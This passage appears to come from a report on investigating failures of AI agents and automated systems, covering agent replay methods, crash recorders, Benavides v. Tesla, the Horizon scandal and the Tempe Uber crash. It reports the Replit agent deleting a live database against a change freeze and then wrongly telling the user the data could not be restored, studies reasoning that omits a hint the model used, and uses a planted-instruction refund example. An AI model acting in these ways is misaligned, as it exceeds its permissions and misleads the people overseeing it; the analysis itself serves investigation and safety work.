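The control matters because agents often recover on their own. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Subtracting the control's result also deals with the problem that led Shah to choose the latest step. In the invented refund example, the agent would avoid the refund in 12 of 20 runs whether the original lookup was repeated or redrawn, so the lookup would score zero.

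In a test of 13 current models on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically clear. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, perhaps because some failures need more than one correction.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Two others had it look up a particular order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five. Canale and Soulis accept that their score rewards repairs wherever they work and does not identify where a failure began. The resulting list of places where a change would have helped is more useful to an investigator who wants to prevent the next failure than to one who has to explain why the agent went wrong.

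### Checking that the replay matches the original

All of these methods assume that the investigator has restored the system to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators should test this assumption with a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing is changed. They name several methods that already replay agents from an intermediate point, including DoVer, *Who&When Pro* and Causal Agent Replay, and find that none reports one.

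They argue more broadly that reading finished runs cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. In one of their examples, a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through the response of an online service, but so did 84.6% of the test cases with a known route. The first figure therefore reflects how the collection was built and doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous.

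To show that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, an investigator can freeze the run, change only that part of the history, and resume the run. The investigator can correct earlier mistakes, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute harmless text of the same length, or insert an error. In one experiment, changing who appeared to have made a wrong claim, while keeping the wording the same, raised the rate at which models corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

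The main test shows how a restored state can look perfect and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each snapshot and compared what followed with the original run, which they call the live run. A fixed set of rules replaced the AI model, so any difference between the runs had to come from the environment.

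| Comparison | States that differed, tools failing 5% of the time | States that differed, tools failing 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot and live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies, compared with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot with the random stream's position, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

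The restored snapshots matched the originals byte for byte, but they did not include the position in the random number sequence. A computer takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. The live run had already used part of this sequence by the time of the snapshot. The restored copies had the same sequence but started again from the beginning, so their tools failed at different moments. Saving the position removed every difference.

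The five copies agreed perfectly with each other because they had all started at the same wrong page. An engineer who tested the replay system only by comparing restored copies with each other would miss this fault. Finding it requires a comparison with the live run or with a state rebuilt from the beginning. In another environment, restoring a copied database file at first did nothing because the software kept using the version in memory, and no error message appeared.

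The final result matched the live run in all 24 states because the rules retried each failed call until it worked. A check of outcomes alone would therefore have found no problem. A language model might respond differently to a failed tool, for example by giving up. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often such differences would change what a real agent does, so the 9 and 20 are a warning about method, not error rates for agent replays in general.

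### Exact replay and equal distributions

A certificate can show either exact replay or equality of distributions. Exact replay means that a restored run repeats the original step by step when nothing is changed and the random numbers are the same. Equality of distributions, a weaker property, means that individual runs differ but each outcome is as likely after a restoration as it was in the live system.

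Whether an investigator needs exact replay or only equal distributions depends on the question. Equal distributions are enough to find out how often the agent would issue the refund from this state, or whether a clearer instruction would make refunds rarer, but not whether this particular refund would still have happened with the same chance events. The same problem arose with the worker and the blurred image, where error rates alone could not settle what would have happened on one occasion. With exact replay, the investigator can keep chance events such as tool failures the same in both versions. Shah thinks this is hard to do for the model's own random choices, because the model is reading a different text after the change.

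To test exact replay, an investigator can replay the incident unchanged and compare the result with the original trace. Comparing distributions requires many ordinary runs from the live system, because the incident happened only once, and a margin of acceptable difference fixed in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in failure rate from 50% to 60%, an investigator needs about 390 runs on each side.

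### Hosted models, withdrawn models and real tools

Exact replay is usually impossible when the model runs on its provider's servers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Some current models do not let the user set the temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time, hosted models often give different answers.

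Shah traces the variation to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from the left and 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

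A model run on the investigator's own machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, can reproduce its replies exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that all 34 calls to a model they controlled gave identical replies. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four replies matched. The hosted test was small and used a temperature of 1.0, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

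Providers also update and withdraw models. Canale and Soulis note that users can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, one whose files are public, but not of a hosted one. If the model is gone, the trace still contains everything it wrote, so an investigator can rebuild the state before any step and test changes to the ordinary software, such as whether a spending limit would have rejected the refund. But the investigator can no longer run the original agent from a changed step. They can substitute another model, which is Shah's policy intervention, but like the substitution test for people, this shows what a different agent would have done.

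Tools with real effects cause a different problem, because a replay connected to the real payment system would refund the customer again. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses stand-ins that return prepared results. A stand-in can return the recorded results only while the agent repeats its recorded requests, and agents soon make different ones. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated runs with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the recorded path. After that point, someone has to guess the results of requests that were never made in the original run, and the replay's accuracy depends on those guesses.

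A change to the agent's history can also conflict with the state of the world. Suppose an agent deleted a folder and then made further mistakes. If the investigator removes the deletion from the history but leaves the folder missing, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the whole effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restore the folder and replay the run from before the deletion.

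### When one of the steps was a person's approval

In the deletion case, an investigator can rerun the agent's proposal step as many times as the budget allows, but cannot repeat the clerk's approval the same way, because the clerk remembers the request and knows the outcome. Asking the clerk again would at best give one more answer, under different circumstances.

Replay can still answer part of the question by showing what a refusal would have changed, whether or not the clerk would ever have refused. The agent receives the clerk's reply like any other outside result, so the investigator can replace "approve" with "refuse" and let the agent continue. If the agent usually deletes the folder by another route, the approval made little difference.

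The recorded approval stops being useful if the investigator changes anything before it. The agent may then ask to archive the folder or delete a different one, which the clerk was never asked to approve. Treating the old "approve" as an answer to the new request is the same mistake as letting the other car follow its recorded path whatever the first car does.

Replay cannot show how likely the clerk would have been to refuse if the screen had shown more, or if the request had come earlier in the day. One substitute is to show the same request to other reviewers. If about 14% refuse, as in Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, an investigator needs about 180 people to measure the rate to within five percentage points. They also have to see the request at the same point in a session as the clerk did, because refusals in that test became rarer as the session went on.

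The reviewers also should not know that the run failed. Canale and Soulis measured how this knowledge affects AI models. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read the whole run and knew the run had failed, but by 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live and could step in once. Three other models showed no clear gap between the two conditions.

A modelled reviewer would be much cheaper than 180 people. The closest examples are the five AI supervisors in the same study, which saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out and could let it pass or replace it. From the published counts, they let through between 91% and 94% of the actions they saw, close to the 97% of permission prompts that users of Claude Code approve. Yet they stepped in at some point in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were going to fail, whereas 86% of Anthropic's human testers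 approved the dangerous command. The tasks were different, but the comparison shows that a model can roughly match people's overall approval rate and still poorly predict how they respond to a request that should be refused.

The findings can also depend on which AI model plays the human. Naagarajan and Streif tested a program that detects failed runs from their text, in conversations where an AI model played the customer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.805 with one model as the customer and 0.547 with another. Anyone who uses a model to play the clerk in a replay should try several models and report whether the conclusion holds.

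The remaining option is to calculate limits on what the clerk would have done and combine them with a replay of the agent. None of these studies does this. Shah replayed agents without any human approvals, as did Canale and Soulis. Hossain and colleagues measured how people answer requests. Their results imply that between 56% and 100% of the people who approved an unsafe request on a short prompt would have refused it on a fuller one.

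Suppose the clerk saw a short prompt and resembles those volunteers, and that the agent leaves the folder alone in 70% of replays after a forced refusal. If the two chances are independent, a fuller prompt would have prevented the deletion with a probability between 39% (0.56 × 0.7) and 70%. More replays would make the 70% more precise, but they can't reduce the uncertainty about what the clerk would have done, which accounts for most of the width of the range.

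## What a record must contain and when it can be trusted

A longer trace of the agent's steps would not remove the uncertainty about the clerk. A record is sufficient if it separates the rival explanations of an event, meaning that it would have looked different under each of them. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two explanations and $r$ is the record, the ratio

$$\frac{P(r \mid E_1)}{P(r \mid E_2)}$$

measures how well the record separates them. If the ratio is 1, the record is equally likely either way and doesn't help, however large it is.

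Suppose a car that can keep its lane by itself hits a motorway barrier at 08:14:36. One log records the speed, steering angle, accelerator position and brake pressure ten times a second for the last 20 seconds, 800 numbers in all. They show the steering wheel turning to the right just before the impact. A second log has only three entries: the system asked the driver to take over at 08:14:29, the driver's steering overrode the system at 08:14:34, and the car hit the barrier at 08:14:36.

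Investigators can't tell from the first log who was in control, because the steering angle is the same whether a person or a motor turns the wheel. The second log shows that the driver was in control, but the driver may have grabbed the wheel to correct a swerve that the software had started. To test this, investigators need both logs, with closely matching clocks, to see whether the turn began before or after 08:14:34. They can judge whether a record is sufficient only after listing the explanations it has to distinguish.

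### What existing recorders capture

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, control positions and the state of the autopilot. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other sounds, including alarms. Together they usually show who or what was flying, and often what the crew believed was happening. They give less evidence of what the pilots saw. On Air France Flight 447, the data recorder stored the airspeed displayed on the left side of the cockpit but not on the right, where the pilot at the controls sat.

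The event data recorder in an American car stores a few seconds of speed, pedal use, seat-belt status and airbag timing around a crash. The federal rule for it is Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the recording before a crash from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the total for each measurement from about 10 readings to about 200. After three industry petitions (School Bus Fleet, 2025), NHTSA delayed the change. The final version (Federal Register, 2026) requires a quarter of each manufacturer's applicable vehicles to comply in the year from 1 September 2028. The share rises each year to 100% in September 2031, according to *USA*, a summary by the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

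The longer recording, with twenty times as many readings, will make reconstructions of speed and braking much better. But the rule's list of measurements covers the car and the driver's inputs, not whether software was steering, so the recording still can't show whether the driver or the software was in control.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a separate data store that logs when the system is activated, when it prompts the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. According to Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition*, such a store should make clear "who was requested to drive" and "who was actually driving", which can differ during a handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that the store's main purposes are to monitor safety and to identify when the system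 was in control. Deciding liability is not one of its purposes, though others may use the data for that.

| Recorder | Shows who was in control | Shows what the human saw |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft data recorder | usually | partly, through some of the displayed values |
| Cockpit voice recorder | sometimes, from speech and alarms | only what the crew mentioned |
| US car event data recorder | no | no |
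| Regulation 157 data store | yes | only that the system asked the driver to take over |

A takeover request gives indirect evidence about the car's own displays. UNECE explains that the regulation requires the car to suspend anything those displays are showing for other activities as soon as it asks the driver to take over. An investigator can infer that a film on the dashboard stopped, but not that the driver looked up from a phone.

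Privacy is one reason for the gaps in records. The European rules for car event recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude information about the driver, the car's location, and the date and time of the event. Without a timestamp, an investigator has to align the recording with another log by matching the moment of impact.

### A black box for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that would record a robot's internal states as well as its movements, so that an investigator could find out why it made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers for discussion a draft standard that covers sensor data, motor data and control decisions. The decisions matter because, when a robot drops a cup, a recording of the hand's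 movement alone would look much the same whether the robot decided to let go or decided to hold on and had a motor fail.

The researchers also stage accidents to try out the method. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one acted out by volunteers, one of whom wore an exoskeleton, a robotic frame fitted to the body. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, compared their testimony with the black box data, and tried to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it.

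In a staged accident, unlike a real one, the organisers know what happened and can check the investigators' answer. A staged accident is also easier to investigate, since nobody involved fears losing a job or a lawsuit. The black box can record the exoskeleton's movements and the commands behind them, but not the wearer's part in the joint decision, so the investigators still depended on interviews to learn what the wearer had noticed and intended.

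### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot controls speed and steering but requires an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

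The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had exceeded the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut down with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the reason for the shutdown was not recorded.

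The two sides disagreed about whether Autopilot's speed control and the emergency brake were still active while McGee was pressing the pedal. The answer can depend on how far the driver presses it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that a driver in a later Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. McGee never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way, which left Autopilot at least partly engaged. A log that recorded only "accelerator pressed" would not distinguish the two crashes.

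A record must also go back far enough to include relevant warnings. The dashboard warned McGee 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake, and this was his last alert before the shutdown. Even a recorder that keeps the 20 seconds before a crash would not have captured it.

#### The missing data

After a serious crash, a Tesla compresses its camera, sensor and software data into a file that the company calls a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that one car uploaded its snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after a fatal crash, and that the servers confirmed it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

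The victims' side asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced front-camera video and some diagnostic logs but said it could not find a snapshot. The same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that Tesla had searched its indexes for the car's identification numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. The dispute went through two hearings in 2024. That August, the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years.

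Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker working for the victims' side, known online as greentheonly, strongly objected because starting the computer can trigger automatic processes, such as software updates, that may overwrite deleted files. He worked from a copy of the chip instead, and within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

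Tesla then admitted that it had had the data all along. The victims' lawyers accused it of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and an engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on its central database. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She declined to penalize Tesla by deciding the case against it, but ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data.

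#### What the recovered data could settle

The snapshot yielded a video of what the car had detected. The car identified a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planned a path straight through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed how much time McGee would have had if he had been watching. The victims' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him.

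Both were right because they used different contrast cases. McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. The car had 1.9 seconds from the point where the video shows it detecting a vehicle. With the braking values in Regulation 157, it would have needed about 193 feet to stop, so full emergency braking at 170 feet would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph but not prevented the collision. The victims' lawyers claimed that other log data showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have left enough room to stop.

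No crash data could show whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, conceded that any answer would be speculative. Over three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and restarting Autopilot. This is evidence that he relied on the system, but there is no comparable record of how he drove without it.

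#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and it also owed $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation for the Benavides side at $19.5 million. This is 33% of the $59 million that the law firm Hanson Bridgett lists for the parents' suffering, so the jury's percentage set Tesla's share of the compensation.

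Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and others have asked the court to overturn the verdict. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the verdict reversed or the case retried, or at least the punitive award cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

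Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The driver's share of responsibility adds little to the argument, because punishment depends on a company's conduct, not its share of the harm.

The missing data may have influenced the verdict. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over it probably had a "significant impact", while Tesla called the dispute irrelevant. The way Tesla searched its servers in 2023 cannot have contributed to the 2019 crash, so if it swayed the jury, the 33% figure is a less reliable guide to what caused the crash.

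### Intact, complete and still wrong

A record has integrity if it still contains exactly what the system wrote at the time. It is complete if it contains everything the system should have recorded about the event. The material Tesla first produced was genuine but incomplete. Switching on the Autopilot computer would have risked the integrity of the car's own copy.

Investigators can rarely tell from a record alone that something is missing. In the Benavides case, the proof came from a second source, the message confirming that the snapshot had arrived. Cryptographic methods such as hash chains can reveal later changes to a log, but not entries that were false when the software wrote them.

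Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, produced false entries of this kind. Its errors could make a branch appear short of money, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the missing sums. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's data.

English law made these convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that Parliament repealed this requirement, which left a presumption that computers operate correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had wanted the change and told the Law Commission in 1995 that prosecutions would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to Global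 Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

The presumption is defensible because nearly all evidence now passes through a computer, and prosecutions could collapse on technicalities if someone had to prove that every phone and till was working. But a defendant can overturn it only with evidence of a fault, which is usually inside a system that the other side controls. The victims in the Benavides case faced a similar problem until they obtained the car's computers.

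The presumption also wrongly applies a low overall error rate to disputed cases. Suppose that each year the software reports a false shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and a manager steals from another one in 1,000. The software is right about 99.9% of branches, but half of the managers accused of theft are innocent.

Comparing cases could have alerted the Post Office to a possible problem. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. The rise does not prove that the software was faulty, because Horizon might have been detecting thefts that earlier accounts had missed. To tell which explanation was right, the Post Office needed a record such as a log of known software faults and the branches they had affected.

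In 2019 a court found that Horizon contained errors that could cause false shortfalls, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption, which was still in force when the House of Lords debated the matter again in March 2026. In that debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the government seemed to have filed the problem under "too hard to deal with". Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer fault could make their case without access to the system.

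Peers were discussing a change to court procedure that would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, changed the rule on preparing cases, but only regarding who may sit beside a witness.

### What people remember

When a record is missing or incomplete, investigators ask the people involved. McGee told police that he hit the brakes the moment he sat up, but according to the court's order, the car did not brake before it hit the Tahoe. The Tesla technician who examined the car's computers for the police said he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that the unit had been transmitting data at the time.

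Both men may have believed what they said, because people fill gaps in their memory with what they would normally have done, and a driver would normally brake. An investigator should therefore use testimony about physical acts mainly to decide which records to check.

Testimony about beliefs is harder to replace, because no recorder stores what a driver expected the car to do. McGee testified that he thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car, but also that he knew it would not stop in all circumstances and that driving safely was his job. By the time he testified, he knew how the drive had ended and had been involved in litigation over it. In his call to the emergency services, he said that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. The call is better evidence because he made it shortly after the crash and what he said was against his own interest.

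### An AI agent's account of itself

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes, The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had "panicked", run database commands without permission and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. According to The Stack, Replit's guide stated that the function covered database changes.

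The statements in the reply differ greatly in their value as evidence. A log of commands can confirm that the agent ran them, and the earlier messages can confirm that Lemkin had forbidden it. Anyone could test the claim about restoring the data by trying to restore it. But no log could confirm that the agent "panicked". A language model answering such a question generates a plausible explanation from the text it is given, much as it would if asked to explain another agent's run.

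False explanations can also do harm. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the loss of the data would have been a joint failure, because the agent's second error would have caused Lemkin's.

Replit's remedies addressed the agent's access to the live database, which the agent's confession left out. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its restore function, and added a planning-only mode. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, regardless of what leads it to try.

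### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is better evidence than a later explanation because it may have helped cause the act. The Replit agent wrote "panicked" after the deletion, so the word cannot have been part of the cause.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. A model's written reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through that reasoning, and unfaithful if the model gets from the prompt to the answer without using it.

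Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by placing a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 models with public weights, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. In another study, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

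These figures matter most when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a suspected cause. Suppose an investigator who hasn't yet read the reasoning thinks there is a 50% chance that a planted instruction influenced the agent. If influenced agents mention such an instruction 20% of the time and other agents never do, finding no mention lowers that probability only to 44%. If influenced agents mention it 1% of the time, the probability hardly changes. A mention would be much stronger evidence, because in this example only influenced agents make one.

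*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model couldn't do the task without it. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's calculation of a refund over several lines is therefore better evidence of how it reached its decision than a paragraph justifying a choice it could have made at once. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier finding that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but that comparison covered only three reasoning models and one type of hint.

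An investigator who can replay the run can test the reasoning in that run instead of relying on averages. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors the reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the support agent in the refund case wrote that it was paying because the item had arrived broken. The investigator edits the customer's message to say that the item arrived intact, leaves the planted instruction in place and resumes the run 20 times. If the agent still issues the refund 18 times, the broken item wasn't necessary for the refund.

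Even so, the broken item and the planted instruction might each have been enough to produce the refund, as in the leak case. The investigator therefore also has to remove only the instruction, and then remove both. If refunds stop only when both are gone, the agent gave a true reason, the broken item, but left out the instruction, which was just as effective.

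## How accident boards reach and word their findings

An investigator who shows that the broken item and the planted instruction were each enough to produce the refund still has to state this in a sentence that somebody can act on. Accident boards routinely write such sentences. Boards are not supposed to assign blame, but many readers will remember only that sentence, and the order of causes in it affects who gets blamed.

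### What a board is for

Most accident boards follow the model of Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent and have free access to the wreckage, the recordings and other evidence.

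A court has to decide a dispute between two sides, even if their evidence is poor. A regulator such as NHTSA enforces rules and can order a recall, but it may also have to judge whether its own rules were part of the problem. The NTSB has no rules of its own to defend. It can subpoena documents and testimony, but it can't fine a company or force it to change a product, and its recommendations aren't legally binding.

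The NTSB's report on the 2018 crash in Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the board's investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". US law bars any part of such a report from evidence in a civil action for damages, which should make people more willing to talk to investigators. But the law does not mention criminal trials, and litigants can use the separate factual reports in which investigators set out measurements and interviews without conclusions about the cause.

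### From launch to final report

After a serious accident, the NTSB sends a team under an investigator-in-charge, who divides the work among specialist groups. In the Tempe investigation, the groups covered the highway, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the onboard recorders. Each group gathers evidence and writes a factual report. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page account of the Tempe car's software, came from a group led by one of the board's investigators. The board usually publishes a short preliminary report within weeks, as it did for the school bus event in Austin, and later opens a public file of the factual reports.

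Staff then analyse the facts and draft the final report. The board's members, whom the president appoints, debate the draft and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. For major accidents, they do so at a meeting open to the public under the Government in the Sunshine Act. Members can add their own statements. The Tempe report took 20 months.

### Companies as parties to the investigation

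The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and cannot employ an expert on every engine or driving program. It therefore designates parties, which are organisations that can supply technical knowledge and whose products or activities were involved in the accident. Their engineers join the investigation's groups, help to collect evidence and check the factual reports. A party may also submit proposed findings, but only the board's staff write the analysis. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages cannot represent a party.

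The parties to the Tempe investigation were two Volvo companies, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Neither the woman in the driver's seat nor the victim's family was a party. The NTSB named Ford and the city's police as parties for a 2024 crash in San Antonio.

The companies that know most about an accident also have the most to lose, so they may steer an inquiry towards explanations that suit them. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study commissioned by the NTSB, raised this problem. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) shows how it could have happened in Tempe. Three days after the crash, without the operator present, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that their software had recognised the pedestrian but that avoiding her was the operator's job. When the NTSB interviewed the operator the next month, she had a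 lawyer paid by Uber, and Uber's own attorney was also in the room.

Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB at the time, told the magazine that everyone needed Uber to share its findings because the software was proprietary. The final report still criticized Uber, and its most damaging technical facts came from the company's own data. Investigators could partly check that data against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, whose records of some of the same movements matched Uber's. Volvo had an interest in showing that its safety equipment, which Uber had switched off, would have worked.

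Investigators had no such check on what Uber's software had perceived, because only Uber's system had recorded it. When one company holds the only record, the finding depends on that company's honesty, so the party system works best when two parties with opposed interests hold overlapping records.

### Probable cause and contributing factor

US law requires the NTSB to establish the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. Annex 13 defines causes broadly as the acts, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault. Its definition of a contributing factor is more exact. It is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. If $Y = 1$ means that the accident happened, $f$ that the factor was present and $f'$ that it was absent, the part about likelihood is

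$$P(Y_{f'} = 1) < P(Y_f = 1).$$

This definition is easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because the accident might still have happened without the factor. But most of the probable causes that boards name also satisfy it, and neither definition specifies which of several contributing factors to name as the probable cause. The board has to choose, and the Tempe report shows what that choice can involve.

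### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by experimental Uber software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian.

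| Seconds before impact | The software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
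| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked her for more than four seconds without identifying her as a person walking steadily across the road.

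#### The brakes

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. It gave the operator no alert when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, which it started to do 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

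The one-second delay sounds decisive, but removing it alone would have achieved little. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If braking grows at a constant rate $j$ from speed $v_0$, then after $t$ seconds the speed is

$$v = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2.$$

The limit was 5 metres per second cubed. Travelling at the recorded 43.2 mph and about 22 metres away, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph if it had braked immediately at that rate. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Most of the chance to avoid the crash had gone by the time the software recognised the emergency.

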